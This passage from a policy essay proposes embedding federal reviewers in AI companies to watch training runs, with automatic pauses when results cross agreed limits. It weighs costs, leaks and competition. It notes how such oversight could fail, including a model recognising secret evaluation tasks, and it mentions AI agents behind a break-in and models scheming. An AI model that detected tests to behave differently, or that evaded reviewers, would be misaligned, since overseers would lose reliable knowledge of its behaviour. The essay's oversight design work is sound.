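These ratios count only people, which is a serious weakness for an AI company. The hundreds of AI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in would not appear in a count of employees. If AI doubles the pace of a company's research while its staff stays the same size, each reviewer has about twice as much to follow. The federal office should therefore adjust the size of the review team to the number of training runs and the amount of computing the company uses internally. The reviewers will also need their own AI tools, which should not come only from the company under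 review.

The design could fail in several ways. The company might run an important experiment that it doesn't describe as a large training run, and twelve people without complete computing records might not notice. A model might recognise the secret tasks. The company might persuade the federal office to set generous limits before training starts, when nobody has alarming results to cite.

Judging by Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, the most likely failure is that the official hears the warning but waits for more evidence. The pause should therefore be automatic once a result crosses an agreed limit, and anyone who wants to lift it early should have to give written reasons. The official would still have to use judgement on problems that nobody thought to set a limit for, and a president who wants faster AI could appoint someone who rarely sees a reason to pause.

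### Secrecy, scarce experts and speed

AI companies will probably object first that reviewers could leak their secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an improvement to a training method. Bulk data is fairly easy to protect because reviewers can work on the company's computers, which limit how much anyone can copy off them. A short secret is harder to protect because a reviewer can remember it.

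Companies considering a merger handle the same problem by showing sensitive files to a small "clean team" that takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Two of the twelve reviewers could serve as the clean team and tell their colleagues only what those colleagues needed to know. Apollo also suggests starting with old training runs or the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. Brundage and colleagues describe software that protects both sides' secrets during a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

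These precautions answer most of the objection. Reviewers who move between competitors will still carry some knowledge with them, though after a waiting period it will be older. The public will have to decide whether that remaining risk to companies' profits is a good reason to go without reviewers. A leak that helped a hostile government would be more serious, and that risk is the best argument for security clearances in the clean team.

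The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Five developers like the hypothetical one would need 60 reviewers. If each stayed three years, 20 would leave their posts each year and spend six months at the federal office, so the system would need about 70 people in all. Leicht thinks METR is the closest to a complete embedded evaluator, with Apollo catching up, and that most other organisations can do only part of the job.

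Seventy reviewers would still be few compared with the companies' own staff. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $35 million a year, not counting computing. Official recognition would help evaluators recruit, because researchers could see that they might have as much influence outside a company as on its safety team. Apollo adds that evaluators who work across several developers can specialise in problems such as scheming, which no single company has a strong commercial reason to study. It would be sensible to start with two companies and expand from there, because hiring 70 reviewers in a hurry could bring in people who only check whether forms are complete.

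Companies also worry about delay. Tests of a finished model hold up its release, because evaluators can't start until the model is nearly ready. Apollo points out that assessments can run while the model is being trained and needn't delay anything unless they find a problem. Developers might save money by discovering a faulty set of practice tasks a few days earlier, but Apollo doubts this will persuade them, since they are already good at finding the faults that hurt their products.

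Competitors may catch up during a pause. A 14-day pause takes up about a ninth of a four-month run. If only one company accepted such a rule, it would bear the whole burden and might drop the rule under pressure. A law that applied to every large American developer would spread the burden among them, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which is one reason Amodei also wants international coordination.
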